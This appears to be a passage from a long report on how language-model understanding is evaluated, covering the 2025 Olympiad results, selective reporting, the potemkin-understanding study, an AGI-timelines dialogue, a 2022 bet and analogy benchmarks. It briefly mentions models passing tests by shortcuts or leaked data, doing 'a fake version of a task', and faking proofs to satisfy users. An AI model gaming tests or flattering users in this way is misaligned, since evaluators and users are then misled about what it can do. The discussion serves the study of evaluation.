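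The problem persists beyond these sentences. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis on tests of what pronouns refer to, also examines how well models judge whether an event is plausible, a skill these tests require. The best models were less consistent than people. They seemed to lack the orderly hierarchy of concepts that leads a person who thinks any dog could chase a ball to think the same of a terrier.

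### Gold without a new ability

A test can also demand less than its designers believed. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the problems with what AI had already done. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The five problems that the models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they missed was rated 50.

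Two months earlier, Google had announced that another of its models had solved a problem rated 30 in an American competition. In 2024 its specialised system AlphaProof had solved an Olympiad problem rated 40. Winning gold therefore required solving nothing harder than AI systems had already solved. The Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 five problems were rated 25 or lower, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. People who had chosen a gold medal as their threshold could not have known that the 2025 contest would have only one hard problem.

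The problem rated hardest of the five shows why Epoch AI was unimpressed. It concerns functions from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers in which *f*(*a*) always divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*). Since this must hold for every *a* and *b*, the obvious first step is to try particular values. Setting *b* equal to *a* makes the second term a power of *f*(*a*), so *f*(*a*) must divide *a*ᵃ. Trying prime numbers next makes the rest of the problem tractable. The models followed this route, as people do. On the easiest problem, about covering a triangle of points with lines, a person can see that one line must lie along a side and remove it to get a smaller triangle. The models proved this step too, but needed paragraphs of algebra.

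Chen bases his subjective ratings on how hard the problems are for human contestants, so Epoch AI was not calling problems easy merely because a machine had solved them. Epoch AI did find an advance in reliability. With a single submission each, the models wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in a field where computers cannot automatically check proofs written in ordinary language. And a test that gives models little chance to show a new ability provides little evidence about whether they have it.

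Single submissions matter because anyone who tests a model repeatedly can choose which result to report. If a model solves a certain problem on one attempt in four, its chance of solving it at least once in four attempts is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68 per cent, and someone can then announce that it solved the problem. When the testing project MathArena gave the 2025 Olympiad to publicly available models, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 in the best of four attempts. For each attempt, the model wrote 32 solutions and picked a winner by judging them against one another, for a total of 128 solutions. MathArena disclosed this, but a headline writer could easily leave it out.

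*QSTRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about space and time, shows how much the choice of score can matter even when nobody picks out the best attempt. GPT-5.2 answered 78 per cent of one set of questions correctly over three rounds, but only 67 per cent correctly in every round. The paper reports both figures, and both are accurate, but a company advertising the model would quote the higher one and a critic the lower. The same selection can affect a whole field when researchers publish their successes and not their failures. Mitchell says that researchers who report deflating results about AI often hear that such work isn't worth publishing.

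### Exams designed for people

A student who passes a good exam in game theory probably understands game theory. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked why a few questions can justify this conclusion, and whether they can also justify it for a language model. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A student who thinks haiku lines have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A teacher can therefore find the mistake by asking for a definition, without reading many of the student's poems.

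Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* on all the texts relevant to that concept, including possible definitions and examples. It assigns 1 to texts that are valid under the interpretation and 0 to the rest. Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people can have, including mistaken ones. A keystone is a minimal set of texts such that any *f* in *H* that agrees with *c* on the whole set also agrees with *c* on every other text. So a person who classifies every text in a keystone correctly understands the concept.

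Let *L* be the set of interpretations that language models can have. The keystone is a valid test for models if every member of *L* belongs to *H*. But if a model can misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, it may agree with *c* on the whole keystone and disagree with it elsewhere. The team calls this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to complete a poem in that scheme, it tried to rhyme "out" with "soft". It then correctly answered that these words do not rhyme.

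To find out how common this is, the researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it). They treated the definition of each concept as its keystone. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. The model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept, produce an instance that met extra conditions, and edit an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

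The researchers took some care over the examples. They used recent poems that the models could not have trained on, and they recruited economics PhD students to write the game theory questions. For the biases, they took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias.

In a second procedure, Mancoridis and colleagues had models check their own work. In a preliminary version, nine models produced five true and five false examples of every concept, then classified those examples in a separate prompt. In the main version, a model that had correctly answered a question from a standard benchmark wrote five new questions on the same concept, answered them, and graded the answers. It also wrote and graded a slightly wrong version of each answer, which was meant to catch models that marked every answer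 correct. The researchers counted the grades that differed from the expected ones.

| What the model had to do | Published rate | Share of cases that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Recognise its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grade its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

The two columns differ because the researchers doubled the rates for tasks where a model could be right half the time by guessing, so that a rate of 1 means no better than chance. This tells readers that the models were about halfway between perfect classification and guessing. It also makes the rates easy to misread. Classification appears to be the models' weakest use of a concept, although they made fewer mistakes at it than at producing or editing examples. (For classification, one version of the paper prints an overall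 rate of 0.44, but the figures for its seven models average 0.55.)

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the doubling as a way of making the numbers bigger. But the post also wrongly halves the rates for producing and editing examples, which the researchers had not doubled. Its more serious objection is that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a definition is a poor keystone for people too, and that the researchers never gave people their test.

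That omission is a serious weakness, because a potemkin is by definition a mistake that nobody who answered the keystone correctly would make. For one of the harder tasks, a model might have to produce a payoff table for a game with three options for each player, in which all the numbers differ and exactly four outcomes are Pareto optimal (nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse). Plenty of people who understand Pareto optimality would get that wrong the first time. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that people who understood the concept would not make, but they selected those examples, so we can't tell how many of the other errors were like this.

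They have a better answer to the point about memorised definitions. When they made the keystone stricter by requiring correct classifications as well as a correct definition, the models' performance on further questions improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time, so modest results on this measure are compatible with fairly good understanding.

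Another possible problem is that the Reddit posts used to test understanding of psychological biases were ambiguous, and that a majority of three psychologists was not a reliable guide to the right answer. All seven models had higher error rates when spotting biases in these posts (31 to 41 per cent) than when classifying game theory examples. But Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when producing or editing examples of the biases, which would be unlikely if it did not understand them. The samples were also small, with at most eleven produced examples for each model in this domain.

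The self-grading figure is also not clearly a lower bound on misunderstanding, although the researchers say it is. They reason that a model that rejects its own answer must have misunderstood the concept either when it answered or when it graded, and that errors it makes both times go uncounted. This assumes that every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, but the figure would also include arithmetic slips and failures to make the wrong version of an answer wrong enough.

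The test with the models' own examples is more convincing, since a model that rejects what it has just offered as a haiku is inconsistent whatever the right definition is. The LessWrong post is also positive about this part of the study. It notes, without offering an explanation, that models trained to reason were more consistent on this test (o3-mini was wrong in less than 2 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 32 per cent) but no better at grading their own answers. It also concedes that people would probably not fail 20 to 30 per cent of the time on the original tasks, and accepts the study as some evidence that models generalise badly. That conclusion seems fair for the models in the study, all of which date from before the middle of 2025.

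*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a smaller study, found a related gap in newer models playing a market game in which competing sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini followed a correct statement about the game with the correct action in only one of 135 judgements. GPT-5-mini did better. Under one kind of prompt, its statements and its actions were each correct 25.9 per cent of the time, though often not on the same questions. This is not a replication of the potemkin study, because the models there usually began with a correct definition, whereas these two could seldom state the relevant knowledge.

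### What the remedies block

Writing new questions after a model's training has ended prevents it from remembering the answers, but does little to prevent other forms of gaming. The 2025 Olympiad problems were new but did not require the models to do anything new. The questions about time were also new, yet mid-sized models answered them correctly without valid reasoning. A developer who knows what sort of questions to expect can also train a model for them before they are written.

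Researchers can go further by varying a problem systematically. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4 to add 27 and 62, first in base 10 and then in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. The base-10 answer is 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, giving 100. GPT-4 did far better on ordinary sums than on the base-9 versions, although anybody who knows why carrying works can do both with a little care. In another experiment, described by Ananya, models had to say whether one sentence implied another. When the researchers rephrased the second sentence without changing its meaning, using material that was not in the training data, the models changed up to 58 per cent of their decisions.

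But varying a question exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new version. Suppose a model answers Winograd schemas by always choosing the noun it has seen more often. It gets one sentence of each pair right, so it scores 50 per cent on single sentences and zero when both must be correct. A model that associates sports cars with "fast" and mail trucks with "slow" gets both sentences right, because changing "fast" to "slow" also changes which noun it picks. To catch that model, a tester would have to suspect this association and write about an unusually slow sports car.

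Asking the same question several times catches lucky guesses and makes it harder to report only the best attempt. It can also show whether a model tends to miss the same questions repeatedly. If GPT-5.2 had had an independent 78 per cent chance of answering each question in the set from *QSTRBench* correctly, it would have got only about 47 per cent right three times in a row. It actually got 67 per cent, so its errors were concentrated on particular questions. Consistency does not rule out a shortcut, though, since Hans was very consistent as long as he could see a face.

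Giving people the same test keeps researchers from mistaking ordinary difficulty for a weakness peculiar to models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and a range of language models answered everyday questions about cause and effect. Both groups made similar errors when changing a single word changed the right answer. Researchers who tested only the models might have taken those errors as proof that the models did not understand. Such comparisons are rare where they would be most useful. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which warns against substituting models for people in experiments, cites a count of 53 studies, only one of which compared models with people on new scenarios. Comparing scores also cannot show that people and models succeed in the same way, because a model may have seen the answers in training.

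Researchers need to look at how models' answers go wrong. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tested whether models keep track of what characters in a story know. Most models tended to answer from their own knowledge of the story without considering whether the character could have had it. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro did better, though still not as well as people, and Gemini looked for mistakes in stories that had none. An overall score would hide the difference between these two faults, which call for different follow-up tests. Researchers also need to examine the reasoning behind right answers. When Mitchell's group asked models for the rule behind their correct solutions to some visual puzzles, about 30 per cent of the rules were wrong or missed the intended idea.

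Studying errors helps most with shortcuts and least with memorised answers, because a model that has memorised the whole test makes no errors. It also requires developers to publish individual answers, which they often don't. To prevent selective reporting, testers instead have to announce how many attempts a model will get and how they will score them, and then publish every result.

None of this would have made the 2025 Olympiad more informative. The problems were new, the models had one submission each, human contestants sat the same contest, and anyone could read the proofs. The contest lacked a harder problem that a model still had some chance of solving. The only safeguard against such a gap is to ask beforehand what the easiest way to pass would be and whether an existing model could already pass that way.

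## The view that understanding comes in degrees and doubters should name a test

Abram Demski thinks that models are getting better at handling ideas in much the same way they got better at drawing. Image generators learned to draw one or two people well while their crowd scenes still had hands that made no sense. In his dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he calls this kind of limit "conceptual resolution" and expects it to keep rising at about the same pace. If he is right, a model that explains category theory well but misapplies it has some of the same ability as mathematicians, but much less of it. In that case, people should ask how fast the ability is growing rather than when it will arrive.

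### A little of the ability

Demski doesn't think models have every part of this ability to the same degree. He says they can clearly combine learned concepts in new and useful ways, to a limited extent, and that larger models will do it better. He is less sure that they can form new concepts while working on an unfamiliar problem, so that their grasp of it improves as they go. He allows that they may do this "basically not at all", and he expects progress there to depend more on new methods than on size. Demski is therefore least confident about the part closest to what Benson-Tilsen means by understanding, which is also where the two men disagree most.

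Arithmetic also makes Demski hesitate. He believes that models calculate well up to about eight digits and then fail abruptly. A person who gets one digit in a hundred wrong will get about 92 per cent of eight-digit sums right and 85 per cent of sixteen-digit sums, because she is following the same procedure for longer. An abrupt failure suggests that the model never learned the procedure. This inclines him somewhat towards longer timelines, though he thinks the errors might look more human once models are as large as human brains.

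Some commenters on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* were more confident than he was. The commenter who thought creativity was mostly a matter of combining concepts said that models only needed to notice more often when they were doing a fake version of a task and to persist more with long plans. He thought they already did both to some extent.

Another commenter applied this view to Benson-Tilsen's example of a truly new concept, angular momentum. Benson-Tilsen had suggested removing everything about it from a model's training text, then seeing whether the model could learn it from a few examples. The commenter expected that a reasoning model, given several suitable problems, would notice the quantity **r** × **p** for itself. **r** is an object's position relative to a fixed point, **p** is its momentum, and × is the cross product, which combines two vectors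 into a third at right angles to both. The rate of change of **r** × **p** is **v** × **p** + **r** × **F**, where **v** is the velocity and **F** the force. The first term is zero because momentum points the same way as velocity. The second is zero whenever the force points towards or away from the fixed point, as the Sun's gravity does for a planet. The quantity therefore stays constant in many problems that look different, and a system that tried enough combinations of position and momentum would find it.

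Benson-Tilsen admitted that his example had been "very underspecified/confused". He had looked up the history and found that people studied angular momentum in detail well before anyone made the cross product explicit, so he no longer knew whether the training text should include the cross product. The new concept is one step away if the text includes it and much further away if it doesn't. This is also a problem for the commenter, because almost any idea is a combination of something once somebody has found the right parts, and finding them may be most of the work.

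A commenter under the dialogue asked why anyone should expect so much of models when so few people advance human knowledge. The commenter wrote that raising one person takes more than twenty years and several hundred thousand dollars, and that a society might raise a billion people before one of them noticeably advances a particular field. Benson-Tilsen repeated his point that nearly all children have the ability that matters. He added that a laptop running random programs would also produce an AGI eventually, so more attempts help only if the system making them has roughly the right design.

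Benson-Tilsen has since moved a little towards Demski. Prompted by Jude Stiel, he wrote that models might plausibly form some concepts for themselves in an impoverished way, and that a few of these would be new. Both now accept that models may have a little of this ability. Demski infers that they will have more in a couple of years, but Benson-Tilsen says he has still not heard a justification for that inference.

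### How high the ceilings go

Demski first argued from a rough comparison in which GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018 and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023. Given that progress, he thought it would be an odd coincidence if models stopped improving right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because models learn from text that people wrote. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

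He then argued that developers had already raised the ceiling twice by changing their training methods. With ChatGPT in November 2022, they added training on human ratings, which raised the ceiling from what people can write in quantity to what they can recognise as good. Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. In practice the ceiling is lower, since raters often work quickly and the program that learns from them picks up only part of their judgement. With reasoning models, developers raised it again, to what a computer can check.

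At a live debate before the written dialogue, an attendee called TJ suggested that models could approach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. Don Swanson, an information scientist, found an example of such a conclusion in 1986. One group of medical papers described what fish oil does to the blood, and another described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Together they suggested that fish oil might help these patients, but the two groups of researchers did not cite each other and nobody had made the connection.

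Demski goes a step further with what he calls the "inductive closure". Suppose *K* is everything people know, *D* adds whatever follows from a set of statements, and *I* adds the general patterns those statements support. Deduction alone gives *D*(*K*). The inductive closure keeps applying *I* and then *D*, giving *D*(*I*(*D*(*K*))) and so on. Kepler needed the inductive step to get from tables of planetary positions to elliptical orbits, because no finite list of positions implies an ellipse.

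A commenter objected that the deductive closure of the axioms of set theory contains every theorem anyone could prove from them, which is probably more than even a superintelligence could work out. Demski agreed that he should have limited the amount of computation. But with that limit, the ceiling depends on how well the model chooses which conclusions to draw, which is close to the ability in dispute. A closure also contains an enormous number of true statements that nobody would want.

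Demski himself doubted whether models could reach even the deductive ceiling. When he asked them to prove new theorems, they tended to assume what they were supposed to prove, and each new version made the mistake harder to spot. He again blamed training that rewards models for satisfying users. A commenter later cited open problems that models had solved, including two posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models therefore don't always make this mistake, but that doesn't show whether Demski was right about its cause.

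Benson-Tilsen's reply to the whole argument is that a ceiling only describes what a method does not rule out. If carriages have gone from one horse to two, then four, then eight, it doesn't follow that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that much more powerful, but only after people invented several other technologies. He also thinks models' training text leaves out most of what matters, because mathematicians publish their results and rarely describe the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to them. Demski expects models to pick up enough of this anyway, through more of the same kind of progress. He proposed this disagreement as a "double crux", a question whose answer would change both their minds.

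Mateusz Bagiński, who had also attended the debate, compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen names a shortcoming, Demski suggests a fix, and another shortcoming appears, perhaps because they all share a cause that nobody is addressing. Demski answered that AI researchers can fail and try again as often as they like. Bagiński replied that unlimited attempts may well succeed eventually, but that this is a poor reason to expect success by 2030, as the forecast did.

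### Connect-the-dots and BabyLM

Demski suspected that the remaining failures came from poor training or insufficient size, and he cited two pieces of research as signs that they were not fundamental. One was the connect-the-dots study by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024), who further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scattered facts that each revealed very little. In one experiment, the facts were distances between known cities and a place with a made-up name. The trained model could then identify the place as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. The experiment Demski described, in which models wrote the code for an unnamed function, worked the same way. The researchers also found that the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complex patterns.

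The Paris experiment fits Benson-Tilsen's reply that the models had only attached a new label to something they already had. Atticus Wang and colleagues found more support for this reply in 2025. They examined models trained on tasks of this kind and found that, in many cases, the training had in effect added one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which pushed it towards a general concept. Adding a fixed pattern can select a concept the model can already represent, but it is hard to see how it could build a new one. The original study still shows that models can draw conclusions nobody wrote down, which is what Demski needs for his inductive closure, but it is much weaker evidence that they form new concepts.

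The other was BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, in which entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. Demski had thought that transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed far more text than people because they had to memorise many cases where a person would use one generalisation. He would therefore have predicted that nobody could match GPT-2, a 2019 model, with so little text. He changed his mind when he read that entrants had done it by adjusting the design and going over the same text more times.

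"Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?" Benson-Tilsen replied, since GPT-2 was far behind the models of 2025. Demski said the teams had small budgets and a larger effort might reach the level of GPT-4. The organisers' reports give this some support. On the competition's own tests, the winning entries in 2023 beat models trained on trillions of words. In 2024, entries that used more computation generally did better, so computation can apparently make up for some missing text. But those tests mostly covered grammar and fairly simple comprehension. The results show that transformers can learn the form of a language from about as much text as a person encounters, and GPT-2 was never a good example of the abilities Benson-Tilsen cares about.

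### Why name a test in advance

Demski's worry about a "god-of-the-gaps" argument is a reason to ask anyone who doubts that models understand to say now what would change his mind. A commenter called Ryan told Benson-Tilsen that saying so in advance was probably the best way to persuade people who expected AGI within about seven years, provided somebody else could judge the result.

Benson-Tilsen did name three things he thought models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, and match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. He immediately described a way around the last one, even though it sounds easy to judge. Someone could train a small model on the internal activity of a large one and report that the small model had needed very little data.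 He would say this missed the point, and people would accuse him of "moving the goal posts".

Benson-Tilsen later said that he had lowered the figure to 300 to keep the test close to the limit of what he expected, and that 1,000 or 3,000 would have expressed his meaning better. In another version, the model could read only ten times as much as a well-read person, which is far less text. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, and one three-hundredth of that is 50 billion. A person who reads a 100,000-word book every week for thirty years reads about 156 million words, and ten times that is roughly 2 billion tokens. Even if a model passed this harder version, Benson-Tilsen says he would be confused and somewhat more worried, but would not necessarily conclude that AGI was close.

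His loophole is a good reason to write tests carefully, and his description of it has already improved this one. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives a better defence against the charge of moving goalposts, which he calls the "missing update". When a model does something impressive, people rightly conclude that it is more capable than they thought, but they should also conclude that the task required less general intelligence than they thought. This reasoning is sound, but someone who uses it after every success can never be proved wrong. Naming a test in advance limits how often a doubter can use it.

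Cole Wyeth, a sceptic of short timelines who commented on the dialogue, accepted such a limit. He thought models were very bad at acting on their own, and said he would change his mind if they could handle realistic software tasks that take a person eight to sixteen hours. Models now often finish tasks of that length. Benson-Tilsen, though, had told him that he did not consider this kind of ability strong evidence either way, so Wyeth's threshold does not commit Benson-Tilsen to changing his own view.

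### The bet of 2022

In April 2022 a writer on the forum LessWrong gave AI a more than 30 per cent chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, a reply by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, listed seven achievements and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by a given date. Tomás B. accepted with a deadline of 1 January 2026 and $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger accepted with a 2030 deadline, staking $1,500 against $500.

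| Item | What had to happen | Position on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Over 80% in every subject | Averages well above 80%, but no clear pass in every subject |
| Size of a training run | 10³⁰ operations, or hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Operations far short; cost depends on how one prices the hardware |
| MATH, competition problems | Over 90% without a calculator | Reached in 2024 |
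| APPS, programming problems | Over 80% of the hardest level right first time | No clear result, as developers had moved to newer tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal | Reached in July 2025 |
| Household robot | Washes and puts away dishes at near-human speed, with errors below 1% | Not shown |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not shown |

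The two mathematics items were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose both bets. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8 per cent on 500 problems from MATH, though a strict judge might have objected, because the bet excluded models that had trained on the test questions and there was evidence that MATH had leaked into training data. Barnett had already conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, before any of the seven items had clearly happened.

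Hardly any commenters foresaw which items would decide the bet. The original poster, who had by then retracted the post, thought models would probably pass MMLU and APPS but knew less about the mathematics. A commenter who worked with robots expected none of the seven items to be met by 2026 and only the expensive training run by 2030. Another expected all of them by 2024. When Barnett conceded, someone called the training run almost certain by the end of 2023 and thought GPT-4 had probably passed MMLU already. GPT-4 averaged 86.4 per cent, but the bet required more than 80 per cent in each subject. In 2024, researchers found errors in 57 per cent of a sample of MMLU's virology questions, so a model that knew virology perfectly might still have failed.

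Barnett was unusually frank about his mistakes. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult, and he downloaded it only after a Google model scored above 50 per cent in June 2022. He then judged that about 80 per cent of the problems needed no real mathematical insight. The previous record of 6.9 per cent had come from a version of GPT-2, so the low score reflected the model's weakness more than the problems' difficulty. He concluded mainly that the test was easy, and moved his AGI forecast forward by only a few years. One of his opponents thought he should have moved it much further. His small revision was another case of Benson-Tilsen's missing update, this time from someone who was losing money on the test.

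The bet also divided the two sides less than it appeared to. At even odds, Barnett and Besiroglu needed a better than 50 per cent chance of being right about 2026 to profit on average. At three to one, the threshold for 2030 was only 25 per cent, and Barnett said he expected to lose that bet. Several commenters pointed out that someone could therefore give a 30 per cent chance to dangerous AI within seven years and still sensibly decline both bets. Others noted that winnings are worth little after a catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan had dealt with that problem in an earlier bet with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky by paying Yudkowsky in advance, to be paid back if the world survived.

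The bet made one side lose in public and led one of the losers to read the test he had bet on. But it could not show whether models understood anything. Barnett and Besiroglu had chosen achievements that they thought would be easy for any system near AGI, and a system far from AGI may manage them too.

### A tournament on new board games

In the summer of 2025, Demski said he would expect AGI later if language models were still worse than children at games by the end of that year. He excluded Pokémon, because people had already built tools to help models play it and a company could train a model on it specifically. A game that nobody has played would avoid both problems.

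In a separate online discussion of how to test for deep thinking, a commenter proposed inventing three simple board games. Language models would read the rules and play a tournament with people who were also new to the games. The organisers would rate players using Elo, a system from chess in which a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, or about 0.76 for a lead of 200 points. They would average the ratings over the three games and repeat the tournament every year with the same games and new people.

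The commenter also predicted the results and said which outcomes would change his forecast for AGI, as few proposals of this kind do. He expected GPT-3 and GPT-4 to be hopeless, and GPT-5 to make mostly legal moves but play worse than an average person. If all the models were about equally bad, or GPT-4 was almost as good as GPT-5, he would expect AGI to take longer.

The tournament would be hard to pass from memory in its first year, and an opponent who adapts is harder to fool than a list of questions. Reusing the games would weaken the test, because a model's developers could see them when the organisers ran the model on the developers' computers, and later models might train on published matches. The organisers replace the people every year for this reason, and they should replace the games too.

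A game with new rules can also be an old game in disguise. Suppose two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do, so the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. A player who notices this has found the sort of analogy that Benson-Tilsen asks for, but a player can also win without noticing it, by searching through the possible games. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to choose the nine numbers, and a computer can go through them all in moments.

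That second route is the more serious weakness. Since 2005 researchers have held competitions for programs that receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it straight away. The successful programs rely heavily on search, and nobody thinks they understand much. A language model that could write and run code might build such a program during the tournament, and one that reasoned at length could do some of the same search in words. Forbidding code would help, and so would using games too large to search far into. The organisers could also change a rule halfway through a match and see which players rethought their strategy. Without such changes, the test would give good evidence that a model cannot yet work with unfamiliar rules if it played badly, but much weaker evidence of deep understanding if it played well.

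## Whether models can carry analogies into unfamiliar domains

Someone who sees that the game of picking three numbers from 1 to 9 that add up to 15 has the same structure as noughts and crosses can turn the advice to take the centre square into advice to take the 5. In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure-mapping theory to explain how people do this. According to the theory, people match an object in the familiar domain with an object in the new one when both have the same relations to the things around them, whether or not they look alike. People also prefer to carry over relations that are connected, so that one causes or explains another, and they leave out isolated facts.

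### Pumps and batteries

Physics teachers often compare an electric circuit to water that a pump pushes round a loop of pipe.

| Water in a loop of pipe | Electricity in a circuit |
|---|---|
| Pump | Battery |
| Pipe | Wire |
| Narrow stretch of pipe | Bulb |
| Difference in pressure | Voltage |
| Litres per second | Current |

A pump maintains a difference in pressure, which drives water around a loop, and a narrow stretch slows the flow. Likewise, a battery maintains a voltage, which drives a current, and a bulb resists the current. Water's wetness plays no part in this causal chain, so it does not carry over to the circuit.

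Suppose a pupil understands pumps and wants to know what a second battery would do. Two pumps in a row add their pressures, so the water flows faster. Two pumps side by side, each on its own branch, give the same pressure as one and share the work. She can correctly infer, without being told, that two batteries end to end will make the bulb brighter, and that two side by side will leave it about as bright but last longer.

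Other inferences fail. Water spills from a cut pipe, but electricity does not spill from a cut wire. At the same pressure, a pipe with twice the radius carries sixteen times as much water if the flow is smooth, whereas a wire with twice the radius carries only four times the current. The pupil therefore has to notice where the comparison stops holding. The comparison is a far analogy of the kind Benson-Tilsen asks for, because it connects domains that look different and lets the pupil carry many inferences from one to the other.

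### A shuffled alphabet

Researchers have mostly tested language models on much smaller analogies. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed one popular kind in 1985. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The rule "replace the last letter with d" fits the example equally well and gives ijd. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes wrong answers like this, which follow a plausible but unintended rule.

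Some of these puzzles require more thought. If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to, given that no letter follows z? *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) explains the answer that Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell hoped to capture with Copycat, their computer model of analogy. The rule fails on xyz, but abc begins the alphabet and xyz ends it, which suggests reversing the rule. The solver replaces the first letter with the one before it, instead of the last letter with the one after it, and gets wyz.

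Language models have seen the ordinary alphabet many times, so a model could know that l follows k without being able to apply the idea of a next letter anywhere else. A tester can check for this by shuffling the alphabet. If the new alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z, and mqa changes to mqt, then qat should change to qaz, because z now follows t. A solver that falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer qau, so the tester can identify the cause of the mistake.

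Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including letter-string problems. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell responded by testing letter-string problems with shuffled alphabets. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse on these, while people did about as well as before. Webb and his colleagues replied in 2025 that models improved when they could run code for steps such as counting, which suggested that the models failed partly because they had difficulty tracking positions.

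*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) recounts this dispute and updates the results with scores for five models on the shuffled-alphabet problems that Webb's team designed. The problems covered six operations, such as continuing a sequence, sorting letters and correcting a letter that is out of place. For each operation, each model answered 100 problems with neighbouring letters and another 100 with letters two steps apart.

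| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Every model except GLM-5.3 did better on the two-step problems than the people in the earlier study by Webb's team, who scored 51.5 per cent. The best models no longer show the weakness that Lewis and Mitchell found. OpenAI had already released several successors to GPT-5.4 by the time these results appeared.

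The weaker models still had odd gaps. With letters two steps apart, Qwen3.8-27B corrected the misplaced letter in only 3 per cent of problems, although it must have averaged about 75 per cent on the other five operations. A person who could continue and sort sequences in an unfamiliar alphabet would usually also spot the wrong letter. Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet and do not claim that the scores would hold for others. More importantly, each puzzle requires the model to carry over only one small rule, and the question supplies both the source and the target. GPT-5.4 can clearly apply "next letter" to an order it has never seen, but working out what a second battery does requires much more.

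### Coloured grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, uses more varied rules. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published it in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. Each task shows a few pairs of grids in which each cell is one of ten colours, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In one such task, the first grid contains a stack of coloured shapes, and the second shows the stack without its top and bottom shapes. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. Chollet meant the tasks to require only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry.

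*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85 per cent of a hidden set of problems, and the best entry solved about 54 per cent. An early version of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76 per cent on a similar set, and 88 per cent with more computation. The average person scored 64 per cent on a somewhat easier set.

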